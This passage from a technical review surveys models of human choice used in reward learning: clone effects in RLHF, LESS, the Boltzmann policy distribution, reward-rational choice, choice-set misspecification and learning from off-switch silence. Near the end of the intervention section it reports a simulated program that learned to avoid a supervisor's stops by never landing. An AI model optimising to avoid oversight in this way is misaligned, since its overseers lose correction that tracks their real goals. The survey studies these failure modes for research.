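Annotators usually compare only two answers, and Xu and colleagues found that the flaw is not pronounced in such comparisons. The flaw remains when annotators disagree with each other, because the standard fit then ranks answers by their average win rate against all the other answers in the data, so extra copies can change the ranking. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to B, 50% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. A wins 55% of its comparisons on average and B wins 57.5%, so B ranks first. If we add a copy of B that ties with the original,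 and nobody's preferences change, A's average rises to 56.7% and B's falls to 55%, so A ranks first.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard fit is sensitive to near-copies in this way. They also proved that giving less weight to answers with close neighbours in the data keeps the reward function stable when someone adds near-copies. Their method was steadier than the standard fit in a test on answers to one prompt, with language models as the annotators.

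Xu and colleagues criticize RLHF for assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives, while *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) criticizes it for violating the same principle. Both criticisms are right, because they concern different steps. With the rewards fixed, the formula keeps the odds between two options constant, whatever other options are available. But adding an option to the data changes the fitted rewards, which can reverse a ranking. In the *Jackpot!* simulations, RLHF nearly always chose option B when the data held two options, and switched to R once the data included a third.

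### LESS: discounting an option for its neighbours

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a version of the Boltzmann model for robots that watch people move. Robot paths vary continuously, so every path has near-copies, and some have many more than others. A path that squeezes between two obstacles has few neighbours, while one across open space has a great many. Their model, LESS (short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), divides each path's usual weight by its total similarity to all the available paths:

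P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here R(ξ) is the reward of path ξ, already multiplied by β, and the sum runs over every available path ξ′, including ξ itself. The similarity s can be scaled so that it is 1 for identical paths and close to 0 for paths with nothing in common.

The idea comes from the attribute rule of the economist Faruk Gul and colleagues, in which a person first picks an attribute and then picks among the options that have it. The commuter would first choose between "bus" and "car", and then, after choosing "bus", between the red bus and the blue bus. Bobu and colleagues replaced attributes with a path's features, such as its length or its distance from an obstacle. Because two paths rarely match exactly, they treated similarity as a matter of degree.

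In the case of two left paths and one right path, let s be the similarity between the left paths and assume that neither resembles the right one. Each left path has a total similarity of 1 + s, and the right path has 1. The chance of going left is therefore

[2/(1 + s)] / [2/(1 + s) + 1] = 2/(3 + s)

If the left paths are identical, the probability of going left is one half, as it should be. At s = 0.5 it is 57%, and at s = 0 it is two thirds, as under Boltzmann. Bobu and colleagues illustrate the reverse case, with one path on the left and three very similar paths on the right. Boltzmann gives each path a probability of one quarter. LESS gives the left path one half and each right path one sixth, so the odds of the left path against any one right path are 3 to 1 instead of even, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives by design.

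### Testing LESS on people and on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues tested which model describes people better by asking online participants to choose a path to a goal on a grid with an obstacle in the middle. A control group saw two equally short paths, one on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. A second group of 37 people saw the same two paths and two more on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4).

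This favours LESS, but not as strongly as the p-values suggest. Both predictions depend on the control group's 47.5%, which the test treats as exact even though it comes from only about 40 people. If the true share had been 60%, which can't be ruled out with so small a sample, Boltzmann would have predicted 33%, too close to 41% to distinguish in this study. People also preferred one of the three right-hand paths to the other two, which neither model predicted.

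Bobu and colleagues next tested inference by simulating people who show a robot how to pass two objects, with eight different reward functions and 150 sets of demonstrations for each. As expected, the true reward function received a higher posterior probability when inference used the same model as the simulated people, whether that was LESS or Boltzmann. The simulations also showed that the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration in a crowded region, because the many good alternatives there make the demonstrated path look improbable under every reward function, and too much from a path with few neighbours. In one example, it therefore gave almost no weight to two of the demonstrations and settled on a single explanation, which happened to be correct.

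Finally, 12 people guided a seven-jointed robot arm that carried a coffee mug, keeping it close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. Such an arm could take too many paths to list, so the observer has to work with a random sample of them. Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples of each size, from 10 to 1,000 paths, and measured how much the posterior changed from sample to sample. For single demonstrations in the laptop task, LESS was significantly more consistent than Boltzmann with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, and the two did equally well with 300 or more. When the observer pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, Boltzmann was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues think this is because a few demonstrations in sparse regions dominate the Boltzmann inference and tend to agree with each other. The test measured consistency and not accuracy, so a method that reached the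 same wrong answer from every sample would have had a perfect score.

### Who decides what counts as similar

In LESS, the designer chooses the features and a formula that turns the distance between two paths' features into a similarity. Bobu and colleagues used a bell curve, whose width determines how far apart two paths can be and still count as alike. If the width is so small that no paths count as alike, or so large that they all do, every path gets the same discount and LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model. Bobu and colleagues set the width automatically by fitting a density to the sampled paths. This leaves the designer with one less decision, but the width then depends on how the sampled paths are spread out, not on which paths people regard as alike.

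The features must also include things that people notice but don't care about. A person who only wants a short path may still think of all the paths around the right of an obstacle as one option, so the side affects similarity without affecting reward. Bobu and colleagues tested what happens when the designer overlooks such features by hiding two of them from the simulated robot. Inference with LESS still beat inference with Boltzmann, but the simulated people again followed LESS. Bobu and colleagues warn that LESS may do worse if the missing feature makes the person see all the options as dissimilar, because her choices then approach the Boltzmann model.

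The formula also works poorly when a small change in a path makes a large difference to its value. If a left path and a right path are each worth 2, people choose each half the time. Adding a path that nearly copies the left one (s = 0.9) but knocks over the laptop, and is worth 0, should not make anyone switch sides. Yet LESS cuts the probability of the good left path from 50% to 33% and raises that of the right path to 63%, because it gives the left path less weight for being similar to the bad one. Plain Boltzmann handles this case better, giving each good path 47%.

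An older remedy from economics, McFadden's nested logit model of 1978, avoids this problem. It sorts the options into groups, and the person chooses a group first and then an option within it:

P(group) ∝ exp(μ × V), where V = (1/βₖ) × log Σ exp(βₖ × U)

The sum covers the options in the group, βₖ is the rationality parameter within the group, and μ sets how strongly choices between groups follow value. If μ equals βₖ, the model is plain Boltzmann. With μ = 1 and βₖ = 2, the split between left and right stays almost exactly 50–50 despite the path that hits the laptop, because V depends mainly on the best option in each group.

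Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann model gives the paraphrases 91% in total and the distinct answer 9%. If nested logit puts the paraphrases in one group, their share falls to 76% when μ is half of βₖ and approaches 50% as μ becomes small relative to βₖ. The designer has to choose the groups, and a robot's paths don't fall into neat groups as buses and cars do. As of 2026, Pitis knew of nobody who had developed RLHF with nested logit.

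### A commuter who keeps taking the longer route

LESS treats each choice as independent, so it can't represent a person who makes the same mistake every day. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by one of three routes. Based on length, the rewards are 4 for route A, 5 for B and 1 for C. She takes route A on four days in a row. For the fifth day, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts route B with probability e⁵/(e⁴ + e⁵ + e¹), or 72%. Since the rewards are known, her four walks don't change this prediction, which was also 72% before the first day.

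Laidlaw and Dragan assume instead that a person draws a whole policy once and then keeps it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. Better policies are still exponentially more likely, but a person with a flawed policy will repeat its flaws, and an observer can learn those flaws.

A policy for the commuter gives the probabilities a, b and c of taking routes A, B and C. Its expected reward on any day is 4a + 5b + c, so with β = 1 its weight before the first day is exp(4a + 5b + c). By Bayes' rule, each walk along route A multiplies the weight by a. "Always take B" starts with the greatest weight, but it has a = 0, so the first walk along A reduces its weight to zero. After four walks, each policy has weight a⁴ × exp(4a + 5b + c). Averaging a over all policies with these weights gives a 73% chance of route A on the fifth day, which is Laidlaw and Dragan's figure.

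| Walks seen, all by route A | Chance of A next, Boltzmann | Chance of A next, policy distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 35% |
| 1 | 27% | 52% |
| 2 | 27% | 62% |
| 3 | 27% | 68% |
| 4 | 27% | 73% |

Before the first walk, the policy distribution spreads probability much more evenly across the routes than Boltzmann does with the same β. It gives route C, a poor route, a 19% chance, while Boltzmann gives it 1%, because most of the possible policies mix all three routes. The same β therefore does not mean the same degree of rationality in the two models.

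### Computing a distribution over policies

The average is easy to calculate with three routes and one decision. In a larger task, a policy has a set of probabilities for every state, and nobody can add up the weights of all policies. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution over policies with a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers and returns a probability for each action. Each list of random numbers represents one policy, so drawing a new list is like sampling a new person.

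Laidlaw and Dragan train the network to produce policies that earn high reward and differ from one another. Measuring the variety directly is intractable, so they train a second network to distinguish these policies from policies drawn from a base distribution, which gives each policy's probability before reward is taken into account. The better the second network does this, the further the policies are from the base distribution, and training penalizes the first network for that difference. The choice of base distribution is an assumption about people. They chose one in which most policies nearly always take the same action in the same state, and this predicted real players better than a base distribution with more random policies.

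To predict a particular person, the observer needs to know which lists of random numbers fit what she has done so far. Estimating this directly was slow, and it was less accurate than simulating 50,000 players from the distribution and training another network to predict each player's next action from the earlier ones. The method requires the reward function but no recordings of people.

### Predicting and helping cooks

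Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded human players. The cloned network had learned from many other people's games, while the policy distribution learned only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes.

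Part of this success comes from the "stay" actions, in which the player does nothing. These make up most of the recorded actions, so a model can score well by predicting "stay" most of the time. A version with no reward information appeared to rival the policy distribution until Laidlaw and Dragan removed the "stay" actions, after which it predicted poorly. The Boltzmann model improved without those actions but still did worse than the policy distribution and behaviour cloning. The claim that the Boltzmann model is no better than chance therefore depends on including the "stay" actions.

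Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to play with people, using each human model as the practice partner, and tested them with networks that imitated human players. The partners that had practised with the policy distribution scored consistently higher than those that had practised with the Boltzmann model, and came close to partners trained on human data. Surprisingly, giving a partner a memory of the other player's earlier actions made little difference, though the main attraction of the policy distribution is that it allows adapting to a person's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with memory are hard to train. Another possibility is that the improvement came from practising with many different players rather than from adapting to each one.

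### Habit or preference?

All of these tests used a known reward function, and Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to later work. They expect the new model to improve it, because they think a model that can't explain behaviour under the true reward function can't be used to recover that function from behaviour. That is a good argument against Boltzmann rationality, but it doesn't show how much one could learn about the reward function by using their own model.

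An observer using the policy distribution would learn very little from the commuter. Suppose the observer doesn't know whether route A is worth 4 and B 5, or the other way around. Under the Boltzmann model, each walk along A multiplies the odds that she prefers A by e, so four walks make the odds 55 to 1, compared with only 1.8 to 1 under the policy distribution. Even if she takes A every day for a year, the odds under the policy distribution can't exceed e, or about 2.7 to 1, because a single choice of policy could account for the whole year. The ten choices at the snack counter, which also gave odds of 55 to 1 under the Boltzmann model, give only about 1.4 to 1 for cake under the policy distribution (with β = 1 and the same flat starting weights).

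Whether this caution is right depends on how often the person reconsiders her choice. If the commuter picked her route once and never thought about it again, the Boltzmann observer counts one decision many times. If she weighs up the routes every morning, each walk is new evidence, and an observer using the policy distribution gives it too little weight. An observer who suspects a habit can learn more by watching her make new decisions in other situations than by watching more walks to work.

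In 2018, Cundy and Filan had tried a different method of inferring rewards from people with habits. They added ready-made routines, such as "drive to work", to the person's choice set and applied the Boltzmann formula to routines and single actions alike. If a taxi driver always drives to a certain landmark via her workplace, the observer can attribute the detour to a routine and needn't conclude that she enjoys that road. The method predicted the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game of navigating between Wikipedia pages, much more accurately than standard Bayesian inference. However, the number of combinations of routines that could explain a record of behaviour can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

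A limited literature search found no study that infers rewards with the policy distribution. The closest follow-up it found was *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, in which Osher Lerner lets β vary by state, so a person can be reliably careless in some states and careful in others. Lerner planned to compare this model with Boltzmann and the policy distribution at predicting actions, and with Boltzmann at learning rewards, but reports that the experiments were not done. A lasting error is still hard to separate from a preference in this model, because β and reward appear only as a product and one person's record can't separate them in any state. Lerner proposes observing several people who share a goal but are careless in different states. A mistake they all make in the same state could still look like part of the goal.

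## Reward-rational choice: one model for every kind of feedback

People give robots feedback in many ways, such as telling them what to do, pushing their arms aside or switching them off. Jeon and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a single formula can extract information about reward from all of these. Their model, reward-rational choice, treats any piece of feedback as a choice among the things the person could have said or done. The probability that the person chooses an option increases exponentially with the reward of the robot behaviour it stands for.

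### A choice set and a grounding function

A reward function scores trajectories, so it can't directly score a sentence or the press of a button. To apply the Boltzmann formula, the designer has to supply two things. The choice set C contains all the feedback that the person could have given. The grounding function ψ maps each piece of feedback to the robot behaviour it stands for, which may be one trajectory or a probability distribution over several. The probability that she gives feedback c is then

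P(c | r, C) = exp(β × E[r(ξ)]) / Σ exp(β × E[r(ξ′)])

Here E[r(ξ)] is the average reward of the trajectories that ψ assigns to c. The sum runs over every option c′ in C, and ξ′ stands for the trajectories of c′. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential with their argument about a chooser who is good enough on average.

When a robot shows someone two trajectories and asks which is better, the choice set is explicit. For most other feedback it is implicit, and the designer has to guess what the person considered. Jeon and colleagues see an advantage in implicit choice sets, because someone demonstrating a task searches through far more options than anyone could show her. They also warn that a wrong guess can make reward inference worse.

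| Feedback | Choice set | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have demonstrated | That trajectory |
| Physical correction | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Language | Every instruction the robot can handle | All trajectories that comply, each equally likely |
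| Proxy reward | Every reward function the engineer might have written | What the robot does in training under that reward function |
| Off switch | Press, or do nothing | Press: stay put from now on. Nothing: carry on as planned |
| State of the world on arrival | Every state people could have left behind | All histories that end in that state, each equally likely |

A physical correction moves the robot's arm at one moment, but the person presumably cares about the rest of the movement too. The grounding function therefore finds the path closest to the planned one that keeps the same start and end and passes through the new position. Leaving aside the terms that hold the end points in place,

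ψ(push) = planned path + A⁻¹ × push

The matrix A links neighbouring moments, so the whole path bends smoothly instead of jumping at a single point. If someone presses the robot's arm down towards the table, the robot infers that she prefers the resulting lower path to the paths that other pushes would have produced.

For language, the formula accounts for what the person could have said instead. Suppose a robot stands in front of a pond and someone says "Don't go into the water". The robot can comply by standing still or by walking round the pond. The only other instruction she could give is "Stay there". Suppose she wants the robot to walk round, and values that at 2 and standing still at 0. "Don't go into the water" then has an average value of 1 and "Stay there" a value of 0, so with β = 1 she says "Don't go into the water" 73% of the time. If she wants the robot to stand still, the two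 instructions are worth 1 and 2, and she says "Don't go into the water" only 27% of the time. From a prior of 50%, hearing it raises the probability that she wants the robot to walk round to 73%, while a literal reading would leave it at 50%. Jeon and colleagues note that their formula is equivalent here to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners infer more than the literal meaning of what is said. The inference relies on people choosing specific words, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out.

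A proxy reward is a reward function that an engineer writes and tests in a few training environments. The formula treats it as evidence about those environments only. If none of them contained a rug, a reward function that penalises walking on rugs and one that ignores them would have produced the same behaviour in training. Both therefore remain possible, and the robot has reason to be careful when it comes to a rug. The state of the world is also evidence, because people have already acted in it. If a carpet on the shortest path through a room has no footprints, people have probably been walking round it on purpose.

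People praise or scold a learner according to what they expect of it, so a program may misread them if it treats praise and scolding as rewards of +1 and −1. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes an experiment in which participants trained a virtual dog. They tended to reward an action if the dog had behaved badly before, and to punish the same action if it had behaved better. Jeon and colleagues therefore ground praise to what the robot did and scolding to what the person had expected it to do.

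### Mixing kinds of feedback

Every kind of feedback yields a likelihood for the same reward function, so a robot can combine a demonstration, a correction and a press of the off switch by multiplying their likelihoods. Each kind can have its own β. Jeon and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. A proxy reward that worked in two training environments still left many reward functions possible, and some of these sent the arm too close to the person in two new environments. After one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining reward function produced the right path in all four environments. Jeon and colleagues selected the feedback by hand and assumed that the person always chooses the best option, so a real user might need to give far more feedback.

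The formula can also help a robot decide which kind of feedback to ask for. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed down the reward function fastest at first, and that comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. With five pieces of feedback of a single kind, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions and emergency stops the fewest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best.

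A demonstration beats every alternative from the same starting point, so it rules out many reward functions at once. A comparison rules out fewer, but it can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones. An emergency stop compares a path only with its own beginning, so it provides no information about anything off that path. Larian and colleagues assumed a teacher who never errs, but even then the ranking of feedback types depends on what the teacher gets to comment on. In a grid world with lava, randomly chosen stops were more informative than randomly chosen comparisons, because the stops came just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

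Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is known. This is reasonable if the robot decides which kind to ask for. If the person decides, her choice of one kind over another is itself evidence, and Jeon and colleagues call it the meta-choice. They model it with a second Boltzmann formula:

P(kind i | r) ∝ exp(β₀ × average reward of the behaviour that kind i would lead to)

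Suppose a robot is about to knock over a valuable vase. Its owner can switch it off, which is worth 0, or push it onto a path across the rug, which is worth 1 if she doesn't mind robots on the rug and −10 if she does. She switches it off. If the robot ignores the option to push, it learns nothing about the rug, because she would nearly always prefer stopping to a broken vase. But if she didn't mind the rug, she would have pushed the robot 73% of the time (with β = β₀ = 1), so her choice not to push raises the probability that she does mind from 50% to 79%.

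Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid world with lava, where a person could stop the robot or correct its path. A robot that considered which kind of feedback the person had not used learned more about the reward function and chose better paths in new grids. The advantage grew with β₀. But when the simulated people picked the kind of feedback at random, a robot that assumed they had picked it deliberately made clearly worse inferences. This matters in practice because an owner may press the red button only because it is the one control she remembers.

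### The off switch in numbers

Now suppose the robot doesn't know whether the vase matters. Carrying on is worth −10 if it does and 2 if it doesn't. Stopping is worth 0 either way. The robot's prior that the vase matters is 50%, and β = 1.

| | Vase matters | Vase doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Value of carrying on | −10 | 2 |
| Value of stopping | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that she presses the switch | 99.9955% | 12% |
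| Chance that she does nothing | 0.0045% | 88% |

A press is 8.4 times as likely if the vase matters, so seeing one raises the probability that the vase matters from 50% to 89%. Doing nothing is about 19,000 times as likely if the vase doesn't matter. It is much stronger evidence than a press because the Boltzmann formula makes large mistakes extremely rare. Under the formula, someone who cares about the vase would let the robot smash it only once in 22,000 times.

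But perhaps she was in the next room, had her hands full, or couldn't reach the switch. Then she would have been silent whatever she thought of the vase, because silence was her only option, so the probability should have stayed at 50%. Instead, the robot ends up with odds of 19,000 to 1 in favour of smashing vases, and it would take five presses on later occasions to bring the odds back past even.

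Allowing for even a small chance that she couldn't reach the switch makes silence much weaker evidence. If that chance is 1%, and is independent of how much she values the vase, silence gives odds of only 88 to 1 that the vase doesn't matter. At 10%, the odds are 9 to 1. A press remains just as strong as evidence, because it proves that she could reach the switch.

### When the robot assumes the wrong choice set

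*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies this kind of error in general. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot assumes that she also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it, and infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The robot may have a good likelihood formula for her choices and be wrong only about which packets she considered.

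Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the robot's assumed set of options relates to the person's actual set, and by whether the best option in the two sets combined was available to the person. The assumed set can be smaller than the actual set, larger than it, or only partly overlap it. They leave out cases in which the person chooses something outside the robot's set, because the robot would then detect that its model was wrong and could fall back on a safe policy.

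To see how much each class of error matters, Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrations in four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava and a goal in the corner. The simulated person demonstrated the best path in her own choice set. The robot assumed a different choice set and inferred from this path how she valued lava and extra time steps. For each class, they drew six random pairs of choice sets per grid, 24 in all. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot given the person's real choice set. Regret is negative when the wrong set helped the robot.

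| Class | Robot's assumed set | Could the person pick the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller than hers | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Larger than hers | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Larger than hers | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong choice set usually didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. On average, the errors did almost no harm unless the person couldn't pick the best option.

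The figures for the smaller and the larger set are equal in size and opposite in sign, and Freedman and colleagues proved why. If the best option is in both sets, the person gives the same demonstration whichever set she is actually choosing from. Swapping the two sets then turns any loss from the error into an equal gain. If each pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version, the losses and gains cancel, and the expected regret is zero. This result averages over errors in both directions, so a designer who always errs in the same direction can't count on it.

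The same symmetry applies to confidence. When the robot's set was too small, it became too sure of its conclusions, and when the set was too large, it was too unsure by the same amount. (Under perfect choice one would expect the reverse, because each further option that the person rejected could only rule out more reward functions.)

The worst inferences came when the options the robot assumed the person had only partly overlapped with her actual options. Suppose every path she can demonstrate is long and crosses lava, and she picks the least bad one. If the robot assumes her other options were all shorter paths with less lava, she seems to have picked the worst one, and the robot infers that she likes both lava and long walks. In one case the regret reached 24.7. A few such cases account for most of the average regret of 2.06, so that average is imprecise.

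Freedman and colleagues also tested a bias that real people might have. The simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests an ending. The robot assumed the person was also considering one more path, which avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal. When the person had to demonstrate a long path through lava, the robot concluded that they had rejected the lava-free path. It ended up with a badly wrong posterior and a regret of 0.67.

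They suggest that designers should err on the side of assuming a large choice set, since this makes the harmful kind of overlap less likely. The evidence for this is thin. The average gain of 0.04 from a set that is too large could easily be due to chance with 24 cases, and the goal-bias example, where the regret was substantial, also used a set that was too large.

When a person can't reach the off switch, the robot's choice set is too large. It contains both pressing the switch and staying silent, but she can only stay silent. Freedman and colleagues show that a set that is too large can't produce the worst possible inference if the person has at least two options, because the robot's set must then include something worse than what she picked. Here she has only one option, so that guarantee doesn't apply. If the vase matters, silence is the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot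 updates directly away from the truth. It also can't detect the error from her behaviour, since its model always allows silence as a possible choice.

### Giving silence less weight

The most cautious remedy is to learn nothing from unobserved behaviour. *Parenting* (2019) describes one such method, in which a person gives feedback only on behaviour she has seen. After 50 queries in a grid world with a supervisor present, the program still behaved optimally in 96 of 100 trials without the supervisor. In the other four, it ran into a wall because she was absent.

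A robot can still learn from silence if its model includes more of the reasons for it. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model a person who watches a robot and can take over at any moment. She has to decide before she sees the robot's next action, so her decision depends on what she expects it to do:

P(she intervenes) = Φ(value of her action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 much as the Boltzmann formula does for two options, and c is the effort of intervening. If she expects the robot to steer round the vase anyway, she has no reason to act, so her silence is weak evidence about whether the vase matters. Effort also affects what the robot can infer. If pressing the switch in the earlier example takes an effort of 3, silence gives odds of about 1,100 to 1 instead of 19,000 to 1 that the vase doesn't matter, and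 a press raises the probability that it does to 99% instead of 89%.

Korkmaz and Bıyık use the model to train the robot's policy directly, without inferring a reward function. With a small number of interventions, their method did at least as well as five others on four simulated tasks. But the method had an advantage because the simulated people intervened according to the same model that it assumes. They also ran a robot experiment and a study with human participants.

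Neither remedy lets the robot determine whether the person was paying attention. *LazyDAgger* (2021) notes that methods for learning from interventions assume that someone monitors the system continuously, which may be impractical for large systems. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), current methods still generally leave the monitoring and timing to the operator. It instead trains a second program to decide when to intervene, with a human as a backup. This reduces the operator's workload, but a program's stops are less direct evidence of what the operator wants. People also give less feedback as training goes on, and *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* mentions fatigue as one possible reason. Another possible reason is approval, and an observer who sees only silence can't tell which is the cause.

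Even an attentive supervisor who can always reach the switch may convey little by not using it. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a lunar lander with a supervisor who stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A program that learned only to avoid being stopped kept away from the ground and never landed. Only the best policy avoids interventions if the supervisor intervenes at every departure from the best action, but many useless policies also avoid them if she intervenes only to prevent one particular accident. Pronovost and colleagues got better results by keeping the program close to an earlier policy that was already partly competent at the task.

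### Rankings, demonstrations and the problem of alternatives

For a demonstration, the choice set contains every possible trajectory, and nobody can compute the formula's sum of exponentials over all of them when the reward function is a neural network. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, object that this often makes the formalism hard to use. They add that it cannot express a ranking or that a demonstration shows what not to do.

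Their alternative treats feedback as a partial ordering of trajectories that the program has actually recorded. Each trajectory counts as a Boltzmann choice from a set that contains itself and everything ranked below it. If someone ranks a good trajectory above a fair one and the fair one above a poor one, the likelihood is

[e^G / (e^G + e^F + e^P)] × [e^F / (e^F + e^P)]

where G, F and P are the rewards of the three trajectories, each multiplied by β. A demonstration ranks above everything the learning program does, and a demonstration of failure ranks below it. In tests with simulated feedback, the method clearly outperformed standard ways of combining demonstrations with comparisons when feedback was scarce.

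This keeps the Boltzmann formula and changes the choice sets. The new sets are easier to compute with, but no person chose from them, since the demonstrator never saw most of the program's attempts. The ranking also becomes false once the program performs as well as she does, because it still places her demonstration above the program's later attempts.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, solved the same problem differently. They tested six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including simulated walking robots and motorway driving, and followed reward-rational choice for several of the six. For demonstrations, they assumed that the person preferred her trajectory to random behaviour. They chose random behaviour as the alternative because programs trained better with it than with other imperfect behaviour. That is a sensible engineering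 reason, but the choice isn't based on what a demonstrator considers.

Other kinds of feedback matched or outperformed comparisons in many of these environments, and descriptions of how good certain situations are generally did best. Combining all six kinds had mixed results. It did as well as the best single kind in one simulated running task, but no better than the average of the single kinds in a walking task. Metz and colleagues also found that a reward function could train good behaviour while correlating only weakly with the true one. In a simulated humanoid task, programs that learned from demonstrations came close to expert performance with such a reward function. Good performance in these tests is therefore weak evidence that the method has found what the person wants.

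### A shared model or a shared notation

The formalism gives a robot a way to compare the evidence from a push with the evidence from a sentence. Working it out also led Jeon and colleagues to notice the meta-choice. It can also be applied to kinds of feedback that don't exist yet, such as their example of asking someone to mark the best stretch of a trajectory. The choice set would be all stretches of the same length, each standing for itself, and the formula would give the probability of each choice under a given reward.

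But the designer's two inputs can determine the conclusion. At the pond, "Don't go into the water" raised the probability that the person wanted the robot to walk round from 50% to 73%. Suppose the designer adds "Go round the water" to the list of sentences the person could have said. That would have been the best thing to say if she wanted the robot to walk round, just as "Stay there" would have been if she wanted it to stand still. Her vaguer instruction is now equally likely in both cases (24%), so the probability goes back to 50%, even though the formula and her words haven't changed.

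The grounding function has as much influence. For the untouched carpet, Jeon and colleagues average the reward over all the histories that could have left it clean. Shah and colleagues, who introduced this kind of inference in 2019, added up the probabilities of those histories. Suppose a clean carpet has two possible histories, a sensible one with a reward of 3 and a silly one with a reward of −3, and a trodden carpet has one, with a reward of 1. Averaging gives the clean carpet a reward of 0 and a probability of 27%. Weighting each history by the exponential of its reward and adding up the probabilities gives 88%. The second answer is more plausible, because people rarely act out the silly history. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say they had to modify several earlier methods slightly to fit them into their scheme.

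The designer chooses both the choice set and the grounding function, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the formalism as a whole. Once these are fixed, the model predicts that people give feedback more often when it stands for better behaviour, and that the odds between two options don't depend on the other options. If people don't behave that way, the designer can always revise the choice set or the grounding function and keep the exponential. Something like this happened with punishment, where the literal reading failed in experiments and a new grounding function replaced it.

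The formalism does assume that people choose feedback for the robot behaviour it stands for. It treats occasional worse choices as noise. Any other regular influence on feedback is treated as evidence of preference, unless the designer has built it into the choice set or the grounding function. For example, a polite user who praises whatever the robot does appears to want whatever it does. Jeon and colleagues mention that a designer could add the person's own effort to the reward, as Korkmaz and Bıyık later did for interventions, but each such addition is a new assumption about people.

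Reward-rational choice is therefore best understood as a template for human models, and each completed version needs its own test. The experiments by Jeon, Freedman, Brown, Metz, Larian and their colleagues all used feedback that a program generated from a known reward function. They show that the inference can work when the choice set and the grounding function are right, and how it fails when the choice set is wrong. But they can't show whether people choose their words, pushes and button presses as the model assumes.

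## Models with specific human biases

Some models of choice include specific human failings, such as giving in to temptation, believing something false or looking only a few steps ahead. Most still use the exponential formula for randomness that these failings don't explain, but apply it to values as a biased person would calculate them.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who make a plan and then abandon it. They used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay of d is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1 per day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 now, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. When the thirtieth day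 arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100. An ordinary discount factor γ never causes such a reversal, because each day of delay shrinks every reward by the same proportion.

People with this bias may or may not see it coming. For an action a in state s, viewed from d steps earlier,

Value(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected Value(s′, a′, d + 1)

where U is the full reward and a′ is the action she expects to take next. A Naive planner assumes that her later self will keep counting delays from today. A Sophisticated planner knows that her later self will restart the count at zero. Both then choose by the Boltzmann formula, so some noise remains.

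Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people looking for lunch. A town has a vegetarian café and two branches of the same donut shop, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point, but the short route to the café passes D2. Suppose a donut is worth 10 and a meal at the café 19, each gives its whole reward on arrival, and k = 1.

| Destination | Steps from the start | Value from the start | Value at the last turn before D2 |
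|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 4 | 2.00 | (out of the way) |
| D2 | 5 | 1.67 | 5.00 |
| Café, short route | 7 | 2.38 | 4.75 |
| Café, long route | 8 | 2.11 | (out of the way) |

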